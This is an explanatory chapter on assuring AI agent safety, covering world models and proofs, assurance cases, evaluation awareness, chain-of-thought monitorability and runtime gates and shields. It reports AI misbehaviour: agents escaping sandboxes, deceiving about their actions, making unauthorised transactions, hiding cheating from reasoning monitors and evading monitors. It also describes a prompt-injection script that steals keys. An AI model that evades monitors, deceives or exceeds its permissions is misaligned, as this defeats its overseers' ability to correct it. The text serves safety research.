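Bridge building shows what theory can add to experience. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. They want AI developers to make a similar move, and they propose a family of methods called guaranteed safe AI, which has three components:

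- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world.
- The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a guarantee, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system meets the specification for every input. A weaker one is an upper limit on the probability of a violation. If neither is achievable, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimate of that limit that becomes accurate as the verifier uses more computing power.

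For the laboratory agent, the specification could be that no payment above 1,000 euros leaves the account. In a simple world model, money might leave the account only when the payment tool runs, and the bank would then pay exactly the amount in the call. The verifier would examine the software and prove that the payment tool never passes on a larger amount than the specification allows. The proof would cover every possible invoice, including those no tester would think of.

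#### A guarantee relative to the world model

Now suppose the bank also accepts payment instructions by email. The agent emails the bank about the misprinted invoice, and the bank pays 4,200 euros. The proof contains no error, but the world model left out one way money can leave the account.

The formula for the probability of a history shows how much can go wrong. Let $B$ be the set of histories that violate the specification, and let $M$ be the world model, which stands in for the true environment $\nu$. The verifier proves that $M^{\pi}(B) \leq \varepsilon$, but the laboratory cares about $\nu^{\pi}(B)$. If at each step the model's probability for any set of percepts is within $\delta$ of the true one, then over $T$ steps

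$$\nu^{\pi}(B) \leq \varepsilon + T\delta$$

Suppose the verifier proves a limit of one in a million, the task takes 20 steps, and the model is off by at most one in a thousand at each step. The true probability of a violation could then be as high as 2 per cent, 20,000 times the proven limit. The proof gives $\varepsilon$, but finding $\delta$ requires knowledge of the real bank and suppliers. The inequality also applies only to harm that appears in a history. If the agent's computing load delays someone else's experiment and no percept records the delay, $B$ can't include it.

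#### Objections and replies

Many people doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model for a general agent. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires the model to cover all the future effects that matter to the specification, and for an agent with access to email, these include what people do after reading its messages. The reply is that the model can be deliberately pessimistic. If it includes everything that might happen, along with things that never would, a proof based on it also holds in reality. The laboratory could assume that any message to the bank might trigger a payment of any size. The proof would then hold whatever the bank does, but the agent could not contact the bank at all. Pessimism therefore makes the guarantee more trustworthy but the agent less useful, and for a very general agent the loss of usefulness could be large.

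The specification raises a similar doubt. Designers can't list everything they would object to (the first premise in the argument for monitoring), and having to write the list in mathematics makes this harder. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that terms such as "harm" and "causation" are not easy to formalise in general. They suggest defining harm separately for each setting, or using several specifications at once. Either approach works well for a cap on payments, but neither helps with a harm that nobody thought of.

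It is also hard to prove anything useful about a neural network with billions of parameters. The proponents answer this objection better, because their guarantee applies to the agent together with the hardware and software around it. The laboratory does not need to prove anything about the language model if a few lines of code in the payment tool enforce the cap.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testing also depends on strong assumptions, above all that the test inputs resemble those in use. With a written world model, others can at least see the assumptions and criticise them. This is a good reason to want world models, though it doesn't show that anyone can build one for an open-ended agent.

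Research in 2026 has made progress on small, well-defined parts of the problem. *Stateful CARS* calculates exact probabilities in a world with 10,922 outcomes, and *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* checks tool calls against formal rules before they run. The mathematics in both papers covers actions and records that a computer can list. Modeling a laboratory's bank, suppliers and staff would take far more work.

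### Evidence from operation

An agent in use handles invoices from real suppliers, so its record does not depend on a tester's guess about what it will face. The record can also show that the test's assumptions were false. If 1 per cent of the test invoices contained misprints, but 10 per cent of those the agent handles in use do, the laboratory learns that its test results no longer apply.

The $3/n$ bound works for operational records too, with one correction. If a monitor notices only a fraction $r$ of failures, the chance of seeing none in $n$ tasks is $(1-rp)^n$, and the bound becomes

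$$p \approx \frac{3}{rn}$$

A monitor that catches half of all failures therefore needs twice as many clean tasks to support the same claim. A monitor that catches nothing also produces a clean record, so the laboratory has to estimate $r$ separately, for instance by planting known errors and counting how many the monitor finds.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes two cases in which OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert. In one, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. The new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the point at which the agents escaped their sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. In the other, in September, a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfiguration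 in the system that looks up internet addresses. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

The September case is better evidence than the replayed attack. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident, so its engineers already knew about the attack when they replayed it. Nobody had planned the September breach. Still, two detections provide little information about $r$, because no one knows how many similar events the monitor missed.

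This kind of evidence also costs money. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Evidence from operation comes only after the agent has had a chance to do harm, so it cannot justify the first day of use. The laboratory can limit that harm by starting with a low cap on payments and raising it as the record grows. The record loses some of its value whenever the laboratory changes the agent.

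### An assurance case for the laboratory agent

The main claim of this short case is that no payment above 1,000 euros will leave the account on the agent's orders.

| Step | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent can affect the account only through its four tools. **This step relies on the closed channel.** | An inspection of the server, and a failed attempt by a hired tester to find another route |
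| 2 | The payment tool refuses every amount above 1,000 euros. | A proof about the tool's code that covers every possible amount |
| 3 | The tools for reading files, writing files and sending messages cannot move money or alter the payment tool. | File permissions, tests, and the bank's written confirmation that it ignores payment instructions sent by message |

The argument covers the tools one by one. If the agent has only four ways to affect the account, three of them cannot move money, and the fourth rejects large amounts, then the main claim follows. The case doesn't require anyone to understand the language model. Dependability engineers often rely in this way on a simple component that they can analyse fully. The payment tool acts as a gate, a monitor that can block an action before it takes effect.

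Steps 2 and 3 are about tools on a known list, and step 1 is the claim that the list is complete. Suppose a bug in the file-reading tool lets the agent run a command on the server by using a specially written file name. The agent then has a fifth kind of action, which could include contacting the bank directly with a stolen password. The proof about the payment tool would still be correct, but the agent could make a payment of any size.

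Step 1 is also the hardest to support. The tester who found no other route may have missed one, and a more capable agent may find it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now has its strongest models continuously try to escape its training systems, which is a more demanding version of hiring a tester. It also says the Hugging Face incident showed why the company should not rely on sandboxing alone.

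The laboratory can add evidence from operation by comparing the bank's statement with the payment tool's log every day. A payment on the statement but not in the log would suggest another route to the account. Because the bank produces the statement, this check does not depend on the agent's own record being complete. However, it can only find the payment after the money has gone.

The case also covers less than the laboratory might think. If the agent pays the misprinted invoice in five instalments of 840 euros, the supplier receives 4,200 euros even though every payment is below the cap. Duplicate payments need a separate claim, such as a rate below 1 in 1,000. The evidence for that claim could be 3,000 trials without a duplicate payment, run on a varied sample of past invoices. Someone who did not write the case should look for gaps like these, because the people who wrote it have already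 missed them.

### Safety cases at AI companies

AI companies have discussed safety cases for several years. In 2024, Anthropic sketched some for a hypothetical model at the fourth of its AI Safety Levels, which match precautions to a model's capabilities. In its scenario, the developers can't rule out that the model could cause a catastrophe, or that it could deliberately underperform in capability tests and undermine monitoring. So they can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous, and the model could manipulate some of their usual evidence.

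In 2026, OpenAI began to tie training decisions more directly to evidence. In August, it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it ran smaller ones to test its safeguards and, in words quoted by Help Net Security, "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding".

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. Ideally, this documentation would be as good as a safety case. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

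The guidelines cover training methods, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They recommend checking training data for tasks that reward cheating, tracking whether models recognise tests, attacking the company's own sandboxes to find gaps, storing records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them, and using a live monitor that can pause a run automatically. They apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment.

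In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi lists some of the organisational measures. Staff hold pre-mortems, in which they imagine a run has gone wrong and ask why, and senior leaders must approve the run. He thinks the guidelines are a great improvement if OpenAI fully implements them, but doubts that all of them together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it.

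His doubt seems right, because an assurance case needs more than a list of good practices. The practices produce evidence, but a case also needs a precise claim, such as a limit on the chance that an agent reaches the live internet during a run, and an argument that the evidence supports that claim. OpenAI may agree, since it presents the guidelines as initial elements of future safety cases.

By November, OpenAI had gone further, saying that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. It also says it uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can help. As with Butler and Finelli's program versions, the benefit of extra layers depends on whether they fail together. An agent that can hide its intentions from one monitor may be able to hide them from the others.

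Test evidence has already changed at least one release decision. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. In those tests, according to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. A company can reasonably hold back a model because of a few clear failures like these, but to justify releasing one, it needs evidence about all the failures it has not seen.

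## What a monitor can observe

Evidence about failures that nobody has seen has to come from what a monitor can examine now. One source is the history of actions and percepts. Another is the reasoning that many agents write out before they act, which researchers call the chain of thought. A third is the internal computation behind the actions and reasoning, which consists of the numbers a neural network calculates as it produces each word.

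Suppose an invoice arrives from a supplier the laboratory has never used. The history shows that the agent sent the manager a question. The written reasoning might also include the agent's statement that it couldn't find the supplier in the ledger. The internal computation consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read directly.

### Different policies with the same record

A monitor cannot always tell from the history alone which policy an agent follows. Suppose the laboratory agent follows one of two policies. Under the careful policy $\pi_C$, it asks the manager before paying any new supplier. Under the holiday policy $\pi_H$, it does the same unless the manager's mailbox has sent an automatic holiday reply, in which case it pays without asking. The manager hasn't taken a holiday since the agent started, so the history contains no such reply.

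Let $h = a_1e_1 \ldots a_te_t$ be that record. At every step, both policies gave the same probability to the action the agent took, so the formula for the probability of a history gives

$$\nu^{\pi_C}(h) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi_C(a_k \mid h_{<k})\,\nu(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi_H(a_k \mid h_{<k})\,\nu(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k) = \nu^{\pi_H}(h)$$

By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence,

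$$\frac{P(\pi_C \mid h)}{P(\pi_H \mid h)} = \frac{P(\pi_C)}{P(\pi_H)} \cdot \frac{\nu^{\pi_C}(h)}{\nu^{\pi_H}(h)} = \frac{P(\pi_C)}{P(\pi_H)}$$

If the manager initially thought the careful policy nine times as likely as the holiday policy, she should still think so after 10,000 invoices. A longer record can rule out policies that would have behaved differently by now, but it can't distinguish between these two.

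The environment's probabilities cancel because the environment is assumed to react only to the agent's actions, not to its program (actions-only response). This assumption would fail if a fraudster read the program and sent fake invoices only to agents that would pay them. The two policies would then receive different percepts, and the record would contain some evidence about which one was running.

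Several further assumptions would allow the manager to learn more:

- *The policy depends on only a few features.* If the agent's choice depended only on whether the amount was above the cap, whether the supplier was new and whether the manager was away, there would be eight situations. One example of each would fully determine a policy without randomness. But a language model can respond to any detail of the text it has received, so the real list is far longer.
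- *Every important trigger is common in the record and stays equally common in use.* A clean record then limits the failure rate, as in the earlier calculation for testing, though it says little about rare triggers.
- *Simple policies are more likely.* If the holiday exception adds ten bits to the program, a weighting like AIXI's favours the careful policy by 1,024 to 1. Those odds come entirely from the assumption, and the record doesn't change them.
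- *The monitor can choose the histories.* The laboratory could send a copy of the agent a fake holiday reply and observe what it does. This works only for triggers that someone thinks of, and only if the agent responds to a staged holiday as it would to a real one.

### The absent supervisor

The trigger can also be the presence of the monitor itself. Leike and colleagues built a gridworld to test this. As in their box test, the agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, but here a yellow tile lies on the shortest path. Each episode starts with a 50 per cent chance that a supervisor is present, and the agent can observe whether one is. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on the tile if the supervisor is present and nothing otherwise. The designers want the agent to take the longer path every time, so a hidden score deducts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor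 is present.

Both agents that Leike and colleagues trained learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent. The long path earns more reward under supervision and the short path earns more without it, so an agent can learn this behavior without any intention to deceive.

Someone who watched only the supervised episodes would see perfect behaviour. Watching more of them wouldn't reveal the problem, because the agent behaves differently only in unsupervised episodes. Leike and colleagues compare this with the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test.

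They suggest random inspection as one remedy. Suppose the short path saves four steps, and the agent can't tell whether anyone is watching. If each episode is inspected with probability $p$, stepping on the tile loses the agent $30p$ points on average. The long path is then better when $30p > 4$, which requires inspecting a little over 13 per cent of episodes. But if the agent can recognise an inspection, the original problem returns.

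### Evaluation awareness

Language models can often distinguish evaluations from real use, an ability that Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) call evaluation awareness. For *EvalDetectBench*, they assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models questions such as whether an interaction seemed to serve a practical task or to measure performance.

The main measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested from each company scored higher than that company's older ones.

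The finding that all 12 models beat chance is more secure than their ranking. Li and colleagues found that which model produced a real-use transcript accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in ratings. The choice of questions could also lower a model's score by up to 0.08, more than the 0.05 difference between the oldest and newest OpenAI models. The researchers chose questions separately for each model to reduce this problem.

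A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper bound on awareness, assuming the models answer honestly. Counting how often models mention a test in their reasoning gives a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. By this measure, awareness in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training in 2025.

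OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test using 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past use. Astra, released in September 2026, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, redid the final turn of each task with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6 per cent of cases and Sol's in 2.8 per cent, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original traffic.

In separate tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, the rate for Astra was 41.1 per cent at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the maximum. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. Apollo also had only a few days for testing.

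The effect of awareness on behaviour is less clear. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra received 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI excluded cases where either model's reasoning showed awareness, the reduction was about 57 per cent. Awareness that appears in the reasoning therefore probably doesn't explain the improvement. However, the comparison rests on only 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, and it can't account for awareness that doesn't appear in the reasoning.

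A model that suspects it is being tested can also look more dangerous than it is. AISI found that Astra attacked outside targets in simulated cybersecurity tests and often considered whether the environment was simulated. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, these tests overstate the danger. But the models in Anthropic's incidents had mistaken real systems for part of an exercise, so a model's belief that a target is fake offers little protection.

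### Written reasoning as evidence

A monitor could use the agent's written reasoning to distinguish the laboratory's two policies before the manager goes on holiday. The agent might write "new supplier, so ask" under the careful policy and "she is in today, so ask" under the holiday policy, though its message to her would be the same.

The proof above still applies when the record includes the agent's reasoning, because it also covers two policies that would have written the same words. The reasoning helps only if it is reliably connected to what the agent does.

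*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect such a connection. The first is necessity. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. While a Transformer computes one token (a word or part of a word), information moves only up the stack. It can get from a high layer back to a low one only if the model writes a token and then reads it as input. A calculation with enough consecutive steps therefore has to pass through the written text.

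The other reason is that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Training usually rewards only the final answer, so the reasoning is under less pressure to look harmless. Models have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task, and monitors that read the reasoning have caught misbehaviour that monitors that saw only actions missed.

Korbak and colleagues caution that a hard task may force a model to write out some of its reasoning while the incriminating part stays in the network. Some harmful actions also need very little reasoning, and paying a fraudulent invoice is probably one of them.

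Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for this kind of monitoring to work:

1. The model produces written reasoning and needs it for complex tasks.
2. People can read the reasoning.
3. The reasoning reflects the computation that led to the action.
4. The monitor catches the harmful behaviour that the reasoning reveals.
5. The reasoning adds something to what the actions already show.

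Whether the last condition holds depends on the kind of harm. OpenAI's tests suggest that many highly destructive actions are obvious from the actions alone. Seeing the model's reasoning helps a monitor more when deliberate misbehaviour would look like an honest mistake, for example when a model underperforms on purpose.

#### Training against the monitor

If developers train a model to lose reward whenever a monitor detects cheating in its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it. Because either change avoids the penalty, the reward does not favour honesty over concealment.

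In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on programming problems to pass the visible tests without alerting a monitor that read its reasoning. They then selected a version that cheated often and concealed it. This version cheated on 86.3 per cent of problems, and the monitor caught only 1.4 per cent of the cheating solutions. Because they chose this version for its concealment, the figures show that such a result is possible, not that it is typical.

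They then tried to repair the reasoning without using a monitor at all. For each problem $x$, the model produces $n$ pairs of reasoning $c_i$ and output $y_i$. Each pair earns the reward

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\,\log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, c_i)}{\bar{\pi}_i}$$

where $|y_i|$ is the length of the output and $\bar{\pi}_i$ is the output's average probability across all $n$ samples of reasoning. The reward is high when an output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the other samples of reasoning for the same problem. Suppose there are four samples, and an output has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.275, and the logarithm is $\log(0.8/0.275)$, or about 1.07. If all four samples contained the same bland paragraph, the output would be equally likely after each, and the logarithm would be zero.

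A model could also raise this reward by inventing a private code, so Anwar and colleagues penalise it for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning. With both the reward and the penalty, the model cheated on 26.6 per cent of problems, and the monitor caught only 37.4 per cent of the cheating solutions. Multiplying the averages, undetected cheating fell from about 85 per cent of problems to about 17 per cent.

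#### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in Astra compared with earlier models. OpenAI tested monitors that received only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. Astra was generally harder to judge than Sol from its reasoning alone or from everything, but easier to judge from its actions and outputs alone. Monitors with access to the reasoning still did substantially better than those without it.

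Most of the decrease occurred because Astra writes shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none. When it reasons at greater length, the difference mostly disappears. There are exceptions. In one set of health questions, for example, the testers made a change that shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a seemingly unrelated justification.

Other results weaken the argument from necessity. Astra can do far more than its predecessors with written reasoning switched off, and AISI's tests suggest that the tasks it can complete this way may be about ten times as long. Astra also has more control over the form of its reasoning. Testers asked models to follow rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or alternating upper and lower case. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for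 GPT-5.5. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when instructed to.

OpenAI is still investigating the cause of this greater control. It is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the reasoning directly, and it does not think architectural changes explain the increase. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more reasoning before each written token. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. The experts Fortune quoted worried mainly that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow any of a model's reasoning.

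Davies and Bearman also report that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than past models, but that its reasoning is still legible and informative. The companies mostly rely on their own private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat or compare. None of the three publishes a measure for all five conditions, but each condition has been reported on by at least one of them.

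OpenAI released Astra despite the decrease because the model did better than Sol in its alignment tests. Some of those tests relied on the reasoning that has become less informative. In the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the model's reasoning, so it could have flagged fewer cases simply because the reasoning revealed less. But the improvement is probably real, at least under test conditions, because Astra also did better in tests that measured outcomes. In simulated workplaces, without the confirmation rules that users get by default, it made unauthorised transactions in 6.8 per cent of cases, compared with 38.0 per cent for Sol.

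### Inspecting the internal computation

In principle, the agent's program determines what the agent would do during the manager's holiday, because it fixes the agent's action after every possible history. But there are far too many histories to try, and nobody can yet work out a large neural network's policy by reading the numbers in it.

Researchers can record a network's activations, the values it computes at each layer, and train a small classifier called a probe to predict a particular property from them. In work that Li and colleagues summarise, probes could detect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, in Llama-3.3-70B, whose weights are public. This method does not require the model to mention the test or answer questions honestly.

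Other researchers changed the activations associated with awareness and found that safety-relevant behaviour changed too. This is evidence that awareness affects behaviour, and such evidence is hard to get from text alone. OpenAI acknowledges that its judgements about whether awareness influenced an action, which it bases on Astra's reasoning, do not establish causation.

Outsiders can't use probes on most leading models without the developer's cooperation. Researchers also need labelled examples to train a probe, so someone must already have thought of the property it detects. Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that reliable tools for overseeing agents through their internals would need further research breakthroughs.

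After the training described above, Anwar and colleagues found that both probes and readers of the reasoning became better at predicting unsafe behaviour on three benchmarks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the results for Astra show that auditing methods that go beyond written reasoning are important. The company lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating, but does not yet present it as a replacement for reading the reasoning.

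### When the monitor's findings reach the agent

The formula for the probability of a history does not include a monitor. A real monitor runs on a computer, keeps logs and alerts people, and any of these can affect what the agent later observes. If the laboratory's monitor wrote its comments in the ledger, the agent would read them the next morning, and its policy could then respond to what the monitor had found.

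Telling an agent that it is being monitored can change what the monitor observes. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra could write disproportionately little when told that a monitor was reading its reasoning.

A monitor's findings can also influence later models through training. Developers may use a monitor to find tasks on which a model cheats, fix those tasks, and train again. Korbak and colleagues warn that, over several rounds, this might favour models whose reasoning does not reveal cheating, even if the developers never reward or penalise the reasoning directly. Developers fix only the flaws that the monitor catches, so later models can still exploit the ones it misses.

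*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) proposes "silent monitoring" for tests of AI agents. The monitor collects actions, tool calls and network activity through a one-way channel. It does not question the agent, change its inputs or rewards, or write anything where the agent can read it. Its findings go only to human evaluators and protected storage. If an agent escapes an inner sandbox but remains inside a controlled test environment, the evaluators can watch what it does next without alerting it.

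This separation prevents evaluators from using the findings to correct the agent's behaviour during the test, and detailed recording requires more computing, storage and staff time. Lu proposes silent monitoring as a design and reports no experiment with it. She also notes that the agent may still recognise that someone is monitoring it, and that evaluators must stop the test if the agent could affect real people or systems. The findings therefore stay hidden only until someone acts on them in a way that the agent, or a later model, can detect.

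## What a monitor can prevent

In silent monitoring, people watch the agent without intervening, whereas a gate can block or replace an action before it takes effect. A gate can guarantee that the agent never violates certain requirements, but there are others that no gate can guarantee, even if it observes everything the agent does.

### Safety properties and halting

A requirement is a safety property if every violation can be identified from a finite history. The laboratory's cap is a safety property because a single payment of 4,200 euros violates it, whatever happens afterwards. More formally, let $P$ be the set of acceptable infinite histories. $P$ is a safety property if every infinite history outside $P$ starts with a *bad prefix*, a finite history that has no acceptable continuation.

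"The agent eventually pays every invoice" is a liveness property, meaning it requires something good to happen eventually. An invoice that has gone unpaid for a year does not violate the property, because the agent could still pay it tomorrow. A monitor can therefore never report a violation.

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a requirement. He showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, for three reasons:

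- The monitor sees one run of the program, so the requirement has to classify each run on its own.
- The monitor can't see the future. If a partial run is unacceptable as it stands, the monitor has to stop it, even if a later step would have put things right, because the program might end before that step.
- The monitor has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

The first reason is why a monitor can't enforce some requirements about secrets. Suppose the laboratory agent writes to a supplier on Monday if a confidential experiment succeeded and on Tuesday if it failed. Neither message looks wrong, but the day it is sent reveals the result. A monitor can't detect this leak from a single run, because the run doesn't show what the agent would have done if the experiment had gone the other way.

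A monitor can still prevent such leaks by enforcing a stricter requirement. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. This is a safety property, but it also blocks harmless messages. The strictest requirement forbids everything, and a monitor can enforce it perfectly.

A monitor that can only halt the agent also cannot enforce some safety properties. If the laboratory requires the agent to pay every invoice within 30 days, a violation shows on day 31, so this is a safety property. But halting the agent on day 30 leaves the invoice unpaid, and the deadline still passes. Schneider makes the same point about a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. If the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

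Schneider's result implies that several monitors working together enforce all of their requirements, so the laboratory can build one gate for the cap and another for the list of approved payees, and check each separately.

### Suppressing and inserting actions

*Edit automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes monitors, called edit automata, that can halt a program but can also suppress individual actions while the program continues, and insert actions of their own.

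Because an edit automaton can suppress an action and insert it later, it can enforce some requirements that are not safety properties. Suppose the laboratory agent must eventually follow every payment with a confirmation to the supplier. No finite history violates this requirement, because the confirmation could still come. The automaton can suppress the payment when the agent orders it, wait until the agent sends the confirmation, and then output the payment followed by the confirmation. If the agent never sends the confirmation, the payment is never made, so the requirement still holds.

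The method works only if the monitor can delay the payment without disrupting the agent. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks what remains possible when a gate for a language-model agent has to decide at once and nobody can undo the action. Ray wants the gate to meet two conditions:

- *Soundness*: whatever the agent proposes, the actions that take effect never violate the requirement.
- *Transparency*: if the agent's proposals comply with the requirement, the gate doesn't change any of them.

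A gate can be sound by blocking everything, or transparent by allowing everything. Ray proves that a gate can be both only if the requirement is a safety property and the gate can work out whether any given finite history contains a bad prefix. In that case, the gate checks before each action whether adding it to the history would create a bad prefix, and blocks the action if so.

The confirmation requirement shows why the theorem excludes everything else. If the gate blocks a proposed payment or replaces it with another action, it interferes with an agent that would have confirmed a moment later, so it isn't transparent. If it allows the payment, the agent may never confirm, and the gate can't take the money back, so it isn't sound.

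The laboratory can avoid this problem by requiring a confirmation before each payment instead of after it. That rule is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it.

Engineers can also create the delay that an edit automaton needs. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) built a gate that can release an effect, refuse it, or hold it until more evidence arrives. When the gate holds a change to a file, the agent keeps working on a private copy. When it holds a message whose reply the agent doesn't need, the agent gets a stand-in result. If the agent needs the real reply, as when it fetches a web page, the gate must release or refuse the request immediately.

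In the main example, an agent follows an online guide that tells it to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so the gate holds the change. The agent carries on, and the script runs in the private copy and tries to send the user's secret key to an attacker. The gate blocks the transfer and then discards the script.

Hempel and colleagues tested the gate on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads. The gate cut the share of successful attacks from 47.0 to 2.7 per cent. When not under attack, the agent completed 85.1 per cent of its tasks with the gate and 82.7 per cent without it, so holding effects didn't noticeably reduce its usefulness.

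### Shields

Ray's theorem assumes that blocking is always safe, because a blocked action has no effect. This is right for a rule about the agent's own actions, such as the cap on payments, but can be wrong for a rule about the state of the world, which may get worse while the agent does nothing. Engineers then need a gate that accounts for what could happen later, which researchers call a shield. Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning in 2018.

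A shield uses a model of the environment to compute, for each state, which actions leave the agent able to avoid a violation whatever happens next. Suppose the laboratory's account must never be overdrawn. Each day the agent either pays a 200-euro invoice or waits. If the day ends with less than 200 euros in the account, the bank may charge a 100-euro fee. No money comes in.

The calculation works backwards from the violation:

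1. A balance below zero is a violation.
2. At 0 euros, the agent can only wait, and the fee may overdraw the account. A balance of 0 is therefore unsafe, though it isn't yet a violation.
3. At 100 euros, waiting may lead to a fee and a balance of 0, which is unsafe. Paying overdraws the account immediately. A balance of 100 is therefore unsafe too.
4. At 200 euros, the agent can wait without incurring a fee, so it can stay there forever. This balance is safe, as are all higher ones, and the calculation ends.

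The shield allows an action only if every possible result is a safe balance.

| Balance | Pay 200 euros | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | blocked, because it leaves 0 and a fee may follow | allowed |
| 300 | blocked, because it leaves 100 or, after a fee, 0 | allowed |
| 400 | allowed, because it leaves 200 | allowed |
| 500 | allowed, because it leaves 300 | allowed |

At 300 euros, the shield does better than a gate that checks only for an immediate overdraft. That gate would allow the payment, and fees over the following days could then overdraw the account whatever the agent did.

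The table is reliable only if the model behind it is accurate. If the bank's fee is actually 200 euros on any balance below 400, the shield will allow payments that lead to an overdraft. Ray adds that shields assume a finite model and a reliable test of whether a state is acceptable, and neither is easy to supply for an agent that writes emails.

### Analysing the rules in advance

A gate can enforce a rule one action at a time even when nobody can predict what the rule will do in the long run. Ray considers the basic check of whether a new set of rules can ever block anything. An engineer might want to run this check because a set that never blocks anything probably contains a mistake.

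For some rule languages, no program can check whether an arbitrary set of rules will ever block an action. This is true of any language whose rules can raise and lower two counters and test whether each is zero. A machine with two such counters can carry out any computation, so a rule set can simulate a given program and block the next action when that program finishes. Checking whether the rules ever block an action would then require deciding whether the program ever finishes, which is the halting problem, and no algorithm can solve it for every program.

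Ray also identifies a more limited language in which the check is always possible, though it may take a long time. Counters can only go up, and rules can compare them with fixed numbers but not with each other. Each recipient can have its own counter. A counter that passes a cap of 1,000 euros stays above it, so the analysis can treat all higher totals as the same. Because recipients don't affect one another, analysing one is enough.

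This language covers many useful rules, including spending caps, daily quotas and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. It would also partly close a gap in the laboratory's assurance case, where the agent could pay a 4,200-euro invoice in five instalments of 840 euros. A cap of 1,000 euros per supplier per day would block a second instalment on the same day, because the total would reach 1,680 euros. To enforce the cap, the gate would need a clock that the agent can't alter. The agent could still pay one instalment a day.

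### When the judge makes mistakes

A gate can check without error whether an amount exceeds a cap, but many rules depend on meaning. Enforcing "never email personal data to an outsider" requires judging whether a message contains personal data. This is often done by a language model, which has only part of the agent's information and is sometimes wrong.

The gate can make two kinds of mistake. A *false block* stops a compliant action, and a *miss* lets a violation through. Suppose the judge rates each action high, medium or low risk.

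| Rating | Share of violations | Share of compliant actions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 95% | 1% | 95 |
| Medium | 4% | 9% | 0.44 |
| Low | 1% | 90% | 0.01 |

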